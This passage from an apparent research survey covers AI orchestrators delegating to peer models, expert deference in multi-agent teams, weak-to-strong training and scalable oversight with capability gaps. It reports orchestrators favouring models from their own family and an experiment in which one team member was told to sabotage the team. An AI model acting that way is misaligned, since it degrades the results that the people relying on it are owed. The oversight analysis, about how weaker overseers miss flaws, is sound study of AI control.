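The models in the two-peer test are dated (the newest is GPT-5), and current models may explore better. The test is cheap to repeat, and until someone runs it on current models, an operator can let a short program keep the records and calculate the bonuses. Such a program also tries every new model at least once, whereas a router that relies only on past records has no basis for choosing a model it has never used. A starting estimate based on the new model's name, counted as if it were a few graded answers, could reduce the number of trials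 the program needs.

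## Handing subtasks to other agents and recognising the expert in a team

After choosing a model, an orchestrator, unlike a router, also writes the instructions and works the results into its own answer. Misjudging what another model can do is therefore one of several ways delegation can fail.

### The steps of delegation

| Step | What the orchestrator must estimate | What else can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
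| Notice a subtask it could hand over | Nothing | It splits the task badly, or its instructions discourage delegation |
| Judge its own chance of success | Its own ability | It delegates to save space in its context, whatever its chances |
| Judge each peer's chance | Each peer's ability | It picks a cheap or familiar peer instead of the best one |
| Pass on the context | Nothing | The request omits a detail or adds a false one |
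| Use the result | Whether this answer is correct | The peer doesn't report a problem, or the orchestrator combines the results badly |

Suppose a peer succeeds with probability p when it gets a sound request. The orchestrator writes a sound request with probability c, and makes proper use of a correct result with probability u. If a failure at any step ruins the subtask, delegation succeeds with probability

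c × p × u

If p is 90%, c is 90% and u is 95%, delegating has a 77% chance of success. An orchestrator with an 80% chance of completing the subtask itself should therefore keep it, even though the peer is better at it. It could estimate both abilities perfectly and still wrongly delegate if it overlooked the risk of failure in the handover.

### Delegating to an identical model

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, measured the loss from handing over a task by using the same model as orchestrator and helper, so that neither was more capable. Each prompt asked for several unrelated facts, such as the release years of five books. In one condition, a single agent searched the web for all of them. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access had to pass each item to a helper that could search. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could also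 answer from memory. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models on four kinds of fact, from before and after the models' training cutoffs.

Delegation lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. Across 32 combinations of model, kind of fact and period, forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 and better in 10, while optional delegation did worse in 22 and better in 7. On facts from before the cutoff, the single agent and forced delegation both averaged 77%, and optional delegation averaged 74%. On later facts, the single agent averaged 75%, forced delegation 66% and optional delegation 64%. GPT-5 lost the most, with its accuracy on recent economic growth figures falling from 89% when it searched for itself to 35% when it was forced to delegate.

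Many of the losses came from the context passed to the helper. When asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its helper to find the year of a song with the same title. The helper correctly gave the song's year, 2015. For books released after its cutoff, GPT-5 often told the helper what kind of work the title was, but it was right only 4 to 6% of the time.

Other losses came from problems that helpers didn't report to the orchestrator. A helper returns only its final answer, so the orchestrator has no record that a website blocked access and may send the next request to the same site. When a page was blocked, single agents got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation. Stojanovska and colleagues then instructed helpers to report blocked pages. This raised GPT-5's accuracy on the growth figures by eight or nine points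 but lowered the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b by about the same amount.

Some failures involved a capability estimate even when the models were identical. When delegation was optional, orchestrators answered 21% of items from memory, and they were usually less accurate than when they had to delegate. In one case, gpt-oss-120b recalled the wrong year for a novel, but its helper found the right one when delegation was compulsory. Orchestrators also doubted some correct answers. They rejected fewer than one in 200 outright, but they asked for the same item again after 6.4% of those about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones.

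### Favouring strong or familiar models

When peers differ in ability, the orchestrator also has to choose between them. In a pilot study for *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) gave two orchestrators 300 problems from Humanity's Last Exam and let them call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two open 32-billion-parameter models. The prompt asked for the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passed the work to GPT-5 in 73% of cases, while GPT-5, when it was the orchestrator, called itself or GPT-5-mini in 98%.

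Su and colleagues treat these figures as evidence of two biases, one towards the strongest model regardless of cost and one towards models from the orchestrator's own family, but the pilot can't establish either. Without tools, GPT-5 solves 23.4% of these problems and Qwen3-8B solves 3.2%, so relying on GPT-5 may be the right choice for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were also probably the two strongest models available, so an unbiased orchestrator with accurate estimates might have chosen them almost as often.

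The main experiments are more informative because they show how the scores changed. The table gives the share of Humanity's Last Exam problems solved when the orchestrator had only basic tools, such as web search and a code interpreter, and when it could also call other models. The number of calls is the average per problem across this exam and two other benchmarks.

| Orchestrator | Basic tools | With other models | Model called most often |
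|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7% | 30.6% | GPT-5 (6.0 calls) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8% | 34.6% | GPT-5 (6.2 calls) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6% | 19.7% | Llama 3.3 70B (4.8 calls) |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 21.2% | GPT-5-mini (5.6 calls) |

Relying on GPT-5 worked well for Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 4.1, even though GPT-5 is a competitor to Claude. Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest case of an orchestrator hurting its results by favouring itself. It called another copy of itself more than twice as often as it called GPT-5, and finished 11 points behind Qwen3-8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters.

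GPT-5 solved fewer problems with other models available than without them, because it gave so much of the work to GPT-5-mini. It may have overrated the smaller model, or it may have put too much weight on saving money, since its average cost per problem fell from 30 cents to 18.

Training can improve these choices. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen3-8B, rewarding correct results and penalising cost and delay. They varied the available models and their prices during training. The trained version solved 37.1% of the exam problems, compared with 30.6% before training, at a third of the cost, and called GPT-5 only 1.6 times per problem. When given written descriptions of a set of models, many of which were not used in training, it solved 22.0%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained version. The reward covers the whole process, so some of the improvement may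 come from splitting up problems better or using the results better.

### Choosing peers by name or by profile

*DecisionBench* tests directly whether information about peers leads to better choices. Gao and colleagues ran 11 models as orchestrators on 425 tasks each, under five conditions. The tasks come from GAIA (questions that need research with tools), τ-bench (the airline and retail customer service tasks) and BFCL (requests that require correct calls to software functions over several turns).

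In one condition, the orchestrator had only the peers' names. In another, it could also look up a profile of each peer's measured past pass rates. In the other three, the prompt included a summary of every peer from the start, and the orchestrator could still look up the full profiles. These profiles came from the same measured pass rates, from two AI judges who had read the peers' earlier work, or from public sources such as developers' claims and leaderboards.

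| What the orchestrator has | Best-suited peer chosen | Delegations scored |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% | 339 |
| Measured profiles to look up | 29.5% | 122 |
| Measured profiles in the prompt | 20.8% | 250 |
| AI judges' profiles in the prompt | 15.5% | 233 |
| Public claims in the prompt | 7.5% | 227 |

When orchestrators saw only names, they chose the best-suited peer 48 times. Random choice, which is right about 10% of the time, would have averaged 34, so the names helped a little. Claude and GPT models did much better at ranking by name in the study by Shan and colleagues, but finding the best of ten is harder than ordering a pair, and several of the peers here have similar pass rates. The result for public claims is too close to 10% to distinguish from random choice.

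The gain from looking up profiles is less impressive than it looks, because the measured profiles contain the same pass rates that Gao and colleagues use to decide which peer is best suited. An orchestrator could have been right nearly every time by identifying the skill it needed, reading every profile and choosing the peer with the highest pass rate for that skill, but orchestrators chose the best-suited peer less than 30% of the time. Some of their other choices may have been reasonable, since the profiles also list costs and the prompt includes cost as a consideration. Profiles based on public claims are at a disadvantage in this comparison, because a developer's claims can point to a different peer than the measured pass rates do.

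Gao and colleagues recommend letting orchestrators look up profiles instead of putting them in the prompt. They suggest that a ready-made list encourages an orchestrator to pick a name without reading the details. The only fair test of this is the comparison between the two conditions with measured profiles (29.5% and 20.8%), and there were so few delegations that the gap could be chance. The larger gap between names only and looking up profiles could also come from the advice on when to delegate, which was included in every condition with profiles but not in the names-only condition.

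The "best-suited" figures mostly show how often orchestrators chose the peer with the best record on one skill, making correctly formatted tool calls. In the conditions with profiles, 83% of the scored delegations have that skill label, which the labelling rules apply to any tool call that fits no other category. The figures also cover only about a third of the delegations implied by the reported rates, presumably because the rules gave the rest no skill label.

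Models varied widely in how often they delegated to others from the same vendor. GPT-5.5 did so at 3.65 times the chance rate, or in about 19 of its 52 delegations, all to GPT-5.4, the only other OpenAI model in the pool. Anthropic's models chose each other about as often as expected by chance. Gemini 3 Flash chose Google's other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1.48 times the chance rate, but this may reflect good judgement, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93% on GAIA. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the smaller Flash model less often than expected by chance.

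### Why better choices did not raise scores

Choosing better peers left the average quality of the finished tasks unchanged. Scores with names only and with profiles to look up were 40.7% and 40.8% on GAIA, 69.5% and 69.4% on τ-bench, and 53.6% and 53.9% on BFCL. Over all three benchmarks, each of the four conditions with profiles scored within one point of the names-only condition, and chance could explain every difference.

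Gao and colleagues offer three reasons. Orchestrators delegated rarely, so even perfect choices would have affected few tasks. The descriptions may be only a rough guide to the right peer, since the two AI judges' rankings of a model's skills correlated at only 0.54 on average. Finally, having descriptions in the prompt may have made orchestrators less likely to look up the full profiles.

The first reason alone may be enough. The reported rates imply about 380 delegations in the 4,675 task runs where orchestrators could look profiles up. If the share going to the best-suited peer rose by 15 percentage points, about 60 delegations would change. Even if every change turned a failed task into a success, the average would rise by only 1.3 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.5. The experiment was therefore too small to detect a benefit of that size.

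Orchestrators also delegated less than half as often when they could look up profiles as when they had only names, without any loss of quality and at a slightly lower cost. Many of the delegations they made with only names were probably unnecessary. The drop may be due more to the advice on when to delegate than to the profiles.

Gao and colleagues calculated an optimistic upper limit on the score an orchestrator could reach by delegating better. They assumed that it hands each whole task to the peer with the best record on the main skill involved, and that this peer succeeds as often as it did before. The limit is 15 points above the actual score on τ-bench, 27 on GAIA and 31 on BFCL.

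These gaps overstate what delegation could achieve. The past records are short, so the best peer's record is probably due partly to luck. That peer would also see only the text the orchestrator sends. Much of the gap also comes from weak orchestrators. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 17% on GAIA and has a ceiling of 80%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no room to improve. An operator could score above 80% by giving GAIA tasks directly to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

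Some models' scores changed much more than the averages did. On GAIA, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 40.6% with names only to 57.1% when it could look up profiles, and it chose the best-suited peer three times as often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse in all four conditions with profiles. But each score comes from one run of 133 tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash's gain is the largest in the experiment, so some of it is probably luck.

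### Descriptions based on experience

Information about peers should matter more when the orchestrator has to delegate. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) requires delegation on 400 problems of eight kinds, including finding the cause of a software failure and writing a long survey from several papers. The orchestrator can't use tools or answer by itself, so it splits up the problem, creates helpers, and chooses one of six models for each helper using descriptions based on public information. The six models averaged 18 to 24 points alone. Delegated results depended heavily on the orchestrator, averaging 50 points with GPT-5.4 and 25 with Qwen3-30B.

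The researchers then had a language model review records of earlier runs and write three kinds of notes for the orchestrator: general workflows, practical tips, and *model cards* describing how each helper model had performed. The notes raised GPT-5.4's scores on four of the eight kinds of problem, by 0.3 to 6.5 points. Removing the model cards lowered scores by 2.5 points on average, more than removing the tips (1.8) or the workflows (1.2).

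This suggests that experience with peers adds useful information to their public descriptions, as past scores did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the study by Zhou and colleagues. However, the differences between the three kinds of notes are small, and there were only 50 problems of each kind. The notes also came from runs on the same benchmark and may help less on other tasks. On a web search task, notes from other kinds of problem lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 19.1 to between 11.4 and 18.5, while notes from the same task raised it to 23.6.

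Gao, Jin and colleagues had a language model grade how well each orchestrator split up problems, delegated them and combined the results. Combining results got the lowest grades overall, and weak orchestrators did especially badly at it, so an orchestrator can pick the right helper and still make poor use of that helper's work.

### Recognising an expert and deferring to one

Members of a team without an orchestrator face a similar problem, because they have to recognise who knows most about the question and then give that member's view enough weight. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, separated these two steps using exercises that psychologists designed for human groups. In two, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president.

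The researchers made one member the expert by giving it the information behind the correct ranking. The four members, all copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini, discussed the problem for four rounds. Each then gave a final answer, and the majority decided. The expert's ranking could therefore win only if other members adopted it. The researchers told some teams who the expert was and instructed them to start from the expert's ranking and change it only for clear reasons. The table shows the average ranking error, measured as the total number of places the items were out of position.

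| Exercise | Expert alone | Team told who the expert is | Team not told | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 14.8 | 25.4 | 25.1 | 16.2 |
| Sea | 20.0 | 30.6 | 31.8 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 1.8 |

Recognising the expert doesn't seem to be the main problem, because naming the expert didn't remove most of the teams' extra error. On the two survival exercises it made almost no difference, and the teams still had over 10 points more error than the expert alone. On the student president exercise, it removed nearly half of the gap between the team and the expert. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion doesn't do much harm by itself.

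The transcripts suggest that teams compromised too much. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit was of little use on the moon and refused to rank it higher, and another member suggested a middle position. On the moon and student president exercises, teams did worse when non-experts proposed more compromises and when experts gave way, and better when non-experts deferred. These are only correlations, but using an automatically optimised prompt with instructions to copy the expert exactly cut the error on the moon exercise from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone had an error of 13.6.

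A team that compromises can be about as accurate as its expert if its members' errors are independent. Suppose an expert typically misplaces an item by one position and each of three non-experts by three. If all their errors are independent, a simple average of the four is typically off by 1.3 positions, only slightly worse than the expert. If the three non-experts all make the same error, the average is off by 2.3. With seven non-experts, the figures are 1.0 and 2.6, so a larger team helps when errors are independent but hurts when they are shared. Pappu and colleagues found that error relative to the expert grew as teams went from two to eight members. Shared errors would produce this pattern, and they are plausible in teams made up of copies of one or two models.

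Compromise also limits the damage from a bad member. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, performance hardly fell. A team that always defers to one member does only as well as that member, so a false label or an inflated reputation would hurt its performance.

For human groups, by contrast, the main obstacle seems to be recognising the expert. Earlier studies that Pappu and colleagues cite found that groups usually beat only their average member when they don't know who the expert is, but match the expert once they learn. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them too ready to compromise, but they haven't compared them with models that lack this training. They also didn't test any human groups themselves, and the models in these exercises date from 2024, so newer models may defer more readily.

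The results on standard AI benchmarks are different. The teams there combined four different models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The expert on each question was a member that had answered it correctly alone, if there was one. Each score in the table comes from 100 questions.

| Benchmark | Team not told | Team told | Best member alone | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
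| GPQA Diamond | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fall 6 to 41% short on these benchmarks. That range compares teams that weren't told who the expert was with the last column, which assumes a perfect choice of expert on every question. Teams that were told beat their best single member on four of the five benchmarks, and on those four they scored 7 to 12 points higher than teams that weren't told. On three of the four, this gain is larger than the remaining gap to a perfect choice, so recognising the expert was the larger obstacle there.

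Teams can't get that help in practice, because the researchers needed the answer key to identify the expert on each question. Without that help, four of the teams scored within about two points of their best member, and the MATH-500 team scored more than ten points below its best member. An operator who knows which model is strongest overall would have done at least as well by asking that model alone, at a fraction of the cost of a four-way discussion.

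## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

The question of when to defer to another model also comes up in training. People may eventually have to train AI systems on tasks they can't judge reliably, so some of their labels would be wrong. Researchers study this problem by having a weak model stand in for people and label the training data for a stronger model. Someone then has to decide when to trust the stronger model's own answer over the label.

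### The performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up this experiment at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They first fine-tuned a small model, meaning that they trained it further on examples of one task with correct answers. This model, the *supervisor*, then labelled new examples and made some mistakes. A larger model, the *student*, learned from these labels alone. To find out how well the student could have done, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct labels, and its score is the *ceiling*. The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

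Gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, or half the gap. A student that copies its supervisor exactly recovers none of the gap, and the fraction recovered is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered a median of about 25% of the gap with the smallest supervisor. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the two models were close in size and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, a standard step in training assistants, and usually recovered about 10% of the gap there.

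Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can beat its supervisor because it already has much of the ability the task requires, so the labels mainly have to bring that ability out. Students do copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

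The measure starts from the supervisor's accuracy rather than the untrained student's, so a student can score high even if the labels helped little. In one experiment in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the supervisor answered 52.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly. The student answered 79.4% correctly before training and 87.0% after training on correct labels, so it had already closed 78% of the gap before it saw any labels. *Trust Functions* uses a different measure, *recovery*, which starts from the untrained student's accuracy. Training on unfiltered labels brought the student to 86.0%, which closes 97% of the gap by the first measure but 87% by recovery.

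### When to trust the student over the label

On a yes-or-no question, the choice between the student's answer and the label matters only when they disagree, and then exactly one of them is right. Suppose the student gives "yes" a 70% chance, its confidence is well calibrated, and the label is "no". If the supervisor is right on 80% of such questions and the two models' errors are independent, the probability of "yes" is

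(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%

The label is the better choice here. But if the supervisor is right on only 60% of such questions, the probability of "yes" rises to 61% and the student's answer is better. Choosing between them therefore requires estimating how capable both models are on this kind of question.

The method that worked best for Burns and colleagues on language tasks does without these estimates. It mixes the student's own prediction into the answer that the student trains on:

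training target = (1 − α) × label + α × student's prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α is usually 0.5. If the label gives "yes" a 30% chance and the student's prediction rounds to "yes", the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. At this weight, the label can weaken the student's answer but never reverse it, which works well when the student is right in most disagreements. The method raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student, but did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small.

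### Using labels only where the student needs them

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) choose for each question whether to train the student on its own answer or on the supervisor's label. The student, Qwen-14B, first answers science exam questions from ARC, a dataset with known answers. It then learns to predict from a question alone whether its answer will be right. On a new task, it trains on its own answer if this prediction is above 0.8, and otherwise on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table gives the percentage of the gap recovered.

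| Supervisor and task | Labels only | Confidence method of Burns and colleagues | Best of six earlier methods | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 3.9 | −10.8 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 44.6 |

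The selective method does best in every row, but the gains are modest. With GPT-2 as supervisor, it improves on the best earlier method, raising accuracy from 82.2% to 83.3% on SciQ (science questions) and from 66.3% to 68.6% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text), where the ceiling is 89.9%. With the confidence method, the student scored 62.2% on BoolQ, below its supervisor's 64.9%.

The selective method also has an advantage over the earlier methods because it uses the correct answers to ARC. To check how much this matters, Lang and colleagues trained the student on ARC in the same way but ignored its predictions and used the supervisor's labels throughout. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, this version recovered 6 to 15 points less of the gap than the full method. Part of that drop comes from this version also leaving out the adjustment towards similar questions.

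The classifier can overrate or underrate the student, and the two errors do different amounts of harm. Suppose the student can answer 800 of 1,000 questions, and the supervisor's labels are right 65% of the time whether or not the student can answer. With a perfect classifier, the student would train on its own 800 correct answers and on labels for the other 200 questions, 130 of them correct, for a total of 930 correct answers. If the classifier overrates the student on 80 questions, the student trains on 80 of its own wrong answers instead of labels, 52 of which would have been correct. If the classifier underrates the student on 80 questions, labels replace 80 correct answers, and 28 of those labels are wrong.

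If the labels are right with probability w, overrating the student loses an average of w correct answers per question, and underrating it loses 1 − w. The threshold should therefore be stricter when the supervisor is more accurate. Lang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 throughout, although GPT-2 scores 65% on SciQ and Qwen-1.8B scores 84%. Overrating the student may also do more harm than this calculation suggests, because a student can easily reproduce its own mistakes but often fails to learn its supervisor's.

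The classifier is least reliable on tasks unlike the one it was trained on. After training on ARC, it predicted the student's success with an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the student succeeds on 80% of the questions in a new task that the classifier scores at 0.8, and a fixed threshold depends on that. Unreliability on new tasks is a serious weakness because weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks without correct labels, so the classifier has to be trained on a different task.

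### Estimating how reliable each label is

Uzunoğlu and colleagues estimate the supervisor's reliability instead of the student's. Their *trust function* is a small network that takes the supervisor's activations at the end of an answer and predicts whether the answer is right. They train it on a dataset with known answers. On a new dataset, the student trains only on the labels that the trust function rates most likely to be right.

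Choosing labels with a trust function works much better than choosing them by the supervisor's stated confidence. In one experiment on competition mathematics, the supervisor solved only about 4% of the test problems. The student's recovery was 92.5% with the trust function, 72.5% with labels chosen without regard to confidence, and 65.0% with labels chosen by stated confidence. With a larger student, stated confidence did about as well as ignoring confidence, and the trust function still did best. Like the classifier of Lang and colleagues, trust functions generalize only to a limited extent. They worked on new datasets in the same format but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

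Some newer methods combine estimates for both models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents search for ways to train a student with 4 billion parameters on labels from a supervisor with 0.5 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. One of the agents' methods estimates how likely each label is to be wrong from the supervisor's confidence, the student's confidence and whether the two agree. It then combines the label with the student's prediction by Bayes' rule, as in the example above, and repeats the process as the student improves. This method recovered 78% of the gap, and the agents' best method recovered 97%. Two researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods, the best of which recovered 23%.

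The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the 97% is probably inflated. Their methods' results on other tasks are a better test. The best method also worked for checking mathematics and code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's own predictions were much less accurate. When Wen and colleagues tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They found that the model's own preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. These methods therefore depend on the student making useful predictions to begin with.

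The weak model can also provide criticism instead of labels, which the strong model can use or ignore. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model with 3.8 billion parameters criticised the answers of one with 14 billion, which then revised them. On a test of following instructions, the larger model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. But it reached 68.3% even with critiques selected because they had turned correct answers into wrong ones, so much of the gain may come from having a second try. On difficult science questions, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. For training, Jin and colleagues keep only the critiques that lead to a correct revision, which again requires an answer key.

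### Predicting a strong model's success with a weaker one

Yang, Zhu and colleagues reported in *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (December 2024) that small models could predict with high accuracy whether a frontier model would answer a factual question correctly.

The same group tested this more widely in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), using 15 open models to predict the success of two stronger ones on six benchmarks. With Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, but only 0.64 on the MMLU exam. Predictions were also weaker on benchmarks that require a lot of reasoning, and transferred poorly from one dataset to another. Larger predictors weren't necessarily better. Accuracy depended more on how well a predictor's internal representation of the questions matched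 the pattern of the stronger model's successes.

The weak model only reads the question, and a probe fitted to the strong model's graded answers turns the weak model's activations into a probability that the strong model will answer correctly. The activations describe the question, while everything specific to the strong model comes from the grades, so these results don't show that a weak model knows what a strong one can do. A model's stated opinion, by contrast, requires no grades and can change when the prompt names a different target, but it depends on what the model has learned about that target and how well it judges difficulty.

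A trained predictor needs grades to learn from, which limits how far it can help with weak-to-strong training, where correct answers are missing. It can learn from a different model's grades, as Xiao and colleagues' shared forecaster did, but that forecaster still needed an answer key for the same exam. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) avoids the need for an answer key by training a small model to forecast how confident a large model will be before the large model runs. But a strong model can be confident and wrong, and trusting it over a label does the most harm in those cases.

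### Whether the student inherits its supervisor's calibration

Methods that compare the student's confidence with the supervisor's work best if both are well calibrated. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student's calibration can't differ much from its supervisor's if their predictions are similar. For yes-or-no questions, their result becomes

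|student's calibration error − supervisor's calibration error| ≤ √(1 − e^−d)

Here d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the supervisor assigns an answer a probability of 70% and the student assigns it 76%, d is about 0.01, and their calibration errors can differ by at most 0.10. If the supervisor's error is 0.15, the student's is then between 0.05 and 0.25. If the student assigns 87% instead, d is about 0.1 and the limit rises to 0.31, so the student's error could be anywhere from 0 (perfect calibration) to 0.46.

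A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor will therefore be badly calibrated too. But a student can't outperform its supervisor by much without disagreeing with it, and the more it disagrees, the less the bound guarantees about its calibration. In tests with small GPT-2 and Pythia models, larger students tended to be more accurate but worse calibrated. An operator who wants to use a student's confidence should measure the student's calibration after training, since the supervisor's calibration is a poor guide to the student's once the two models differ.

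### Which of the supervisor's errors the student inherits

Yao and colleagues also advise choosing a more accurate supervisor, and in their tests the students of better supervisors did better. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show that this advice can fail because a student learns only some of its supervisor's errors.

Suppose a student predicts house prices with a formula that uses only size and age. One supervisor overvalues houses with red doors, and door colour is unrelated to size and age. The student can't see door colours, so these errors average out as it learns. Another supervisor overvalues large houses, and the student learns this error in full. For a student of this kind, Li and Cai show that

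student's error = its error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent

If the first supervisor has a mean squared error of 10, and 9 of that comes from door colours, only the other 1 adds to the student's error. If the second has an error of 4, all related to size, all of it adds to the student's error. The first supervisor is much less accurate but the better teacher. In an example by Li and Cai, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

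This proof covers students that are linear formulas, and all of Li and Cai's experiments use artificial data. In one simulation, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value as teachers was 0.34 when their errors were strongly structured and 0.70 when they weren't. So strongly structured errors made accuracy a poor guide, though not a useless one. Accuracy may be a better guide in Yao and colleagues' experiments because supervisors from one model family probably make similar kinds of errors and differ mainly in how many they make.

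Some evidence from language models suggests that the kind of error matters. Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Students gained more when their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after accounting for the accuracy gap between the two models. Different errors therefore seem to help, though much less than the unadjusted correlation suggests.

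Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that either the supervisor or a copy of the student trained on correct labels got right, but not both. When only the copy was right, the student answered 71.9% correctly, so it mostly avoided repeating the supervisor's mistakes. When only the supervisor was right, the student answered 42.2% correctly. They attribute this to knowledge the student gained from the supervisor, although some of it could be chance, since two training runs of the same model rarely make identical mistakes. If a student can learn things from a weaker supervisor that it wouldn't learn from correct labels, the "ceiling" isn't a true limit, and always trusting the stronger model would discard useful labels.

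An operator can't reliably find the best supervisor by checking how often the candidates agree. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors and students give the same outputs in both cases but the correct answers differ, so only correct labels can distinguish the cases. Training on one supervisor's labels produces a student whose error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in the first case and 3 lower in the second.

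Fortunately, it may not take many. With m supervisors and n correct labels, Li and Cai's method of weighting the supervisors has an expected excess error of at most

v² × (m − 1) / n

where v² is an upper limit on the mean squared size of the correct labels. With three supervisors, 200 labels and v² = 1, the expected excess is at most 0.01, however many features the student uses. For language models, which aren't linear, this number is only a rough guide. An operator could still train one student per supervisor and compare the students on a few hundred questions with correct answers, which tests the supervisors' value as teachers directly.

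## Oversight that depends on knowing the gap between overseer and overseen

A weaker system can also check a stronger one's work after training, for example by reviewing its code before anyone runs it. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. AI models already review other models' work, and researchers have designed more elaborate procedures, such as debates between models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using these procedures in production, so most of the evidence on them comes from experiments and calculations.

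### Decisions that need the size of the gap

The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. An operator needs some idea of its size to choose the cheapest overseer that is still strong enough and to decide how much of the work people should check.

Suppose a system writes 1,000 code changes, 50 of them are flawed, and the operator can tolerate ten flaws. An overseer that catches 80% of the flaws lets ten through, so people don't need to check the changes too. If the gap between overseer and system is wider than the operator thinks and the overseer catches only 40%, 30 flaws get through. People would then have to check about 650 of the accepted changes to bring that down to ten, even if they spot every flaw in the changes they check.

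The operator in the example has to know how far the overseer is behind, not just which system is stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives each system a single capability number, assumes that accuracy rises with it, and places the judge's number below that of at least one of its two advisers, without assuming how far below.

An AI model's opinion is a poor source for the size of the gap between overseer and overseen. The models that Shan and colleagues tested ranked familiar systems well, but their predictions of a system's score were much less reliable for the newest systems. The system that most needs oversight is usually among the newest, and the overseer's training data may not mention it.

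### What a misjudged gap costs

*Elo ratings*, which come from chess, convert a difference in ability into a chance of winning. If the overseer has rating E_o and the system it oversees has rating E_s, the overseer succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_s − E_o)/400))

When the ratings are equal, the overseer succeeds half the time. If it is 200 points behind, its chance of success is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 24%, and if it is 400 points behind, 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. An operator who mistakes a 400-point gap for a 200-point one therefore overestimates the chance of success by a factor of more than 2.5.

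The same mistake matters when the overseer is ahead. An operator who thinks the overseer leads by 400 points expects it to fail 9% of the time, but if the lead is only 200 points, it will fail 24% of the time.

### From general ability to skill at oversight

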